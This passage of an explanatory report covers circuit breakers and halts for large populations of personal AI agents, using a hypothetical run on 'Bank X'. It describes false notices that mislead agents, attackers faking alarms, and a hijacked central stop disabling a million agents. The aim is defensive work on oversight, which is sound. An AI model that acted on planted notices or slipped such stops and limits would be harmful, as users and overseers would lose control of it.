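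Ordinary software should choose the random delay, because copies of the same model could pick similar numbers of minutes if asked for a random one. In the experiment with unseen partners, copies of the same model were bad at giving different answers.

Limits on the size of transfers are simpler. If each agent could move no more than $500 a day, a million agents could take at most $500 million a day out of Bank X. The bank has $1 billion in cash, so it would have two days before it had to sell any loans. A user who urgently needed $5,000 could still make the transfer personally.

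Limits on how often an agent acts would be much less effective. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on each agent's rate of actions and tool use, which would help against one agent stuck in a loop. In a run on Bank X, however, each agent makes a single withdrawal, well within any sensible limit.

A bank can enforce a cap on withdrawals whatever the agents do, but the effect of softer measures, such as a fee for fast withdrawals, depends on how the agents respond. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that a change in incentives either had no effect on a group of agents or shifted the whole group to a different pattern of behaviour. The study didn't test circuit breakers, but its finding is a reason to doubt that a rising fee would reduce withdrawals gradually.

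Asking the user to confirm each transfer slows agents to human speed and can catch some of their mistakes. A user who saw the words "suspend withdrawals from 2 to 4 a.m. on Sunday" next to the request would probably realise that the agent had misread a maintenance notice. But if the notice itself were false, the user would read the same false claim as the agent and might well approve the transfer.

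### Stopping agents that are already running

A registry can remove a malicious skill or package from its catalogue, as PyPI did with the bad releases of LiteLLM, but copies already installed keep working unless something disables them.

Permissions have the same weakness. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that starts negotiating with a limit of $20,000. Its owner then corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked it only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking the limit again immediately before paying would have avoided this. Permissions could also expire quickly, so that an agent must stop if nobody renews them. However, frequent renewal doesn't suit agents that run for a long time, a drawback that Reid and colleagues note for identity credentials.

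The bluntest measure would be for a provider to stop all its agents at once. Meta and OpenAI could presumably do this, because they run their agents mostly on their own computers. Nobody can do it for OpenClaw agents, which run on their owners' machines. The nearest equivalent would be for a model's developer to stop answering requests from OpenClaw agents, which would halt only those that use its model.

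Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. An agent changing its user's travel plans might have cancelled the old flight but not yet booked the new one. It would be safer to stop agents from starting new tasks and let them finish or reverse what they had begun, unless the tasks themselves were the problem.

Agents should resume only after somebody has checked the source. US markets reopen after a fixed 15 minutes because their halts are meant to give traders time to think, but a delay alone doesn't correct a false page. If a million agents resumed in the same second, they could overload the services they use. Restarting them at random times over half an hour would bring the rate back to about 550 a second. Each agent would also need to check that its unfinished tasks still made sense.

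### False alarms and the wrong people in control

A circuit breaker can cause many more needless stops than necessary ones. In the earlier beta-factor example, all million agents failed together on one day in 10,000. Suppose an alarm detects every such failure but also goes off by mistake on one ordinary day in 1,000. It would give about ten false alarms for every real one, with a false alarm roughly every three years. Most users would probably tolerate that if a stop lasted an hour, but not if it froze their payments on the day the rent was due. Weak evidence should therefore trigger only mild actions, such as a short delay on large transfers.

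That calculation assumes that false alarms happen by chance. Someone who wanted to disrupt Bank X could cause one by sending thousands of withdrawal requests, without thousands of accomplices. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly 88 agents per person. A signal that counts agents would be easy to fake on such a site. Counting the bank's verified customers, or the amount of money leaving, would make a false alarm much harder to produce.

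All the agents also share a central stop, so an attacker who took control of it could disable a million agents, and a fault in it could leave them running when they should stop. The stock market has a similar problem because its halts depend on one company's calculation of the S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently as a backup. An agent provider could make its stop less attractive to attackers by having it block only payments and messages, so users could still ask questions. It could also require approval from two people whose accounts use separate login systems.

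The hardest objection to answer is that delay hurts people when the warning is true. Suppose only one provider delayed its agents' withdrawals from Bank X. Its users would be in the queue behind everyone whose agents acted immediately, and some with uninsured deposits would lose money. Providers that compete for users therefore have little reason to delay withdrawals voluntarily. Reid and colleagues make the same argument about shared resources in general, where agents that hold back lose out to agents that don't. A delay would be fairer if the bank applied it to every customer, including those without an agent.

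### Who can act, and what they can see

Somebody with the power to stop the agents may not have the information to know when. The options for personal agents look roughly like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own agent's actions | Refuse a request, limit spending, withdraw permission | Approval before purchases is in use |
| Agent's provider | The activity of its own agents | Stage updates, quarantine a source, pause agents | Pausing individual agents is in use; a coordinated stop is a proposal |
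| Registry | Published versions and downloads | Remove a skill or package | Removal of packages is in use; coordination between registries is a proposal |
| Bank, shop or marketplace | Requests that reach it from any provider's agents | Limit, delay or cancel transactions | Population-wide limits and delays are proposals |
| All of them together | Potentially the whole failure | Halt agents across platforms | Proposal |

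Muse's approval step and OpenAI's monitoring of Dots are already in use, but they are meant to protect individual users and don't necessarily work against common-mode failures. For measures that would cover whole populations, Reid and colleagues rely mainly on the analogy with financial markets and don't report trials with agents. They also assume that an organisation runs at least one of the agents involved, and leave interactions between personal agents to future work.

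They find that any one organisation has less control over agents that operate more openly. A company that runs every agent in a system can watch and stop all of them. The operator of a shared marketplace can do the same under rules that its members have accepted. On the open web, where personal agents do much of their reading, no intermediary sees all the agents. Methods for combining partial records from several companies are at an early stage.

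Payments by agents are becoming easier to monitor. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the shop and both banks in a card payment recognise that an agent made it. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. In principle, these companies could notice if thousands of agents suddenly started buying the same fake software licence. They wouldn't notice agents reading the same wrong refund deadline or false medical claim, because reading involves no payment.

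Incident reporting is similarly incomplete. Public databases such as OSV list malicious packages, and emergency response teams already coordinate responses to conventional cyberattacks. Reid and colleagues propose requiring organisations whose agents share a platform to report incidents to one another. They found that no standards body had brought operators together to arrange joint halts across platforms.

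In a run on Bank X, the bank would see the total number of withdrawals but might not know what had caused them. A provider could see that its agents had all read the same notice, but not how many customers of other providers were leaving. The stock exchanges deal with a similar gap in information by telephone. In March 2020 they opened a conference call with the futures exchanges and regulators before each halt and kept it open until every share was trading again.

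Banks and agent providers could set up such a call without new technology, but the people on it would need to know what they were allowed to do. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across platforms and interrupted other people's business. An operator that expected to be sued for a false alarm might wait until it was certain, which could take longer than the ten minutes Bank X has.
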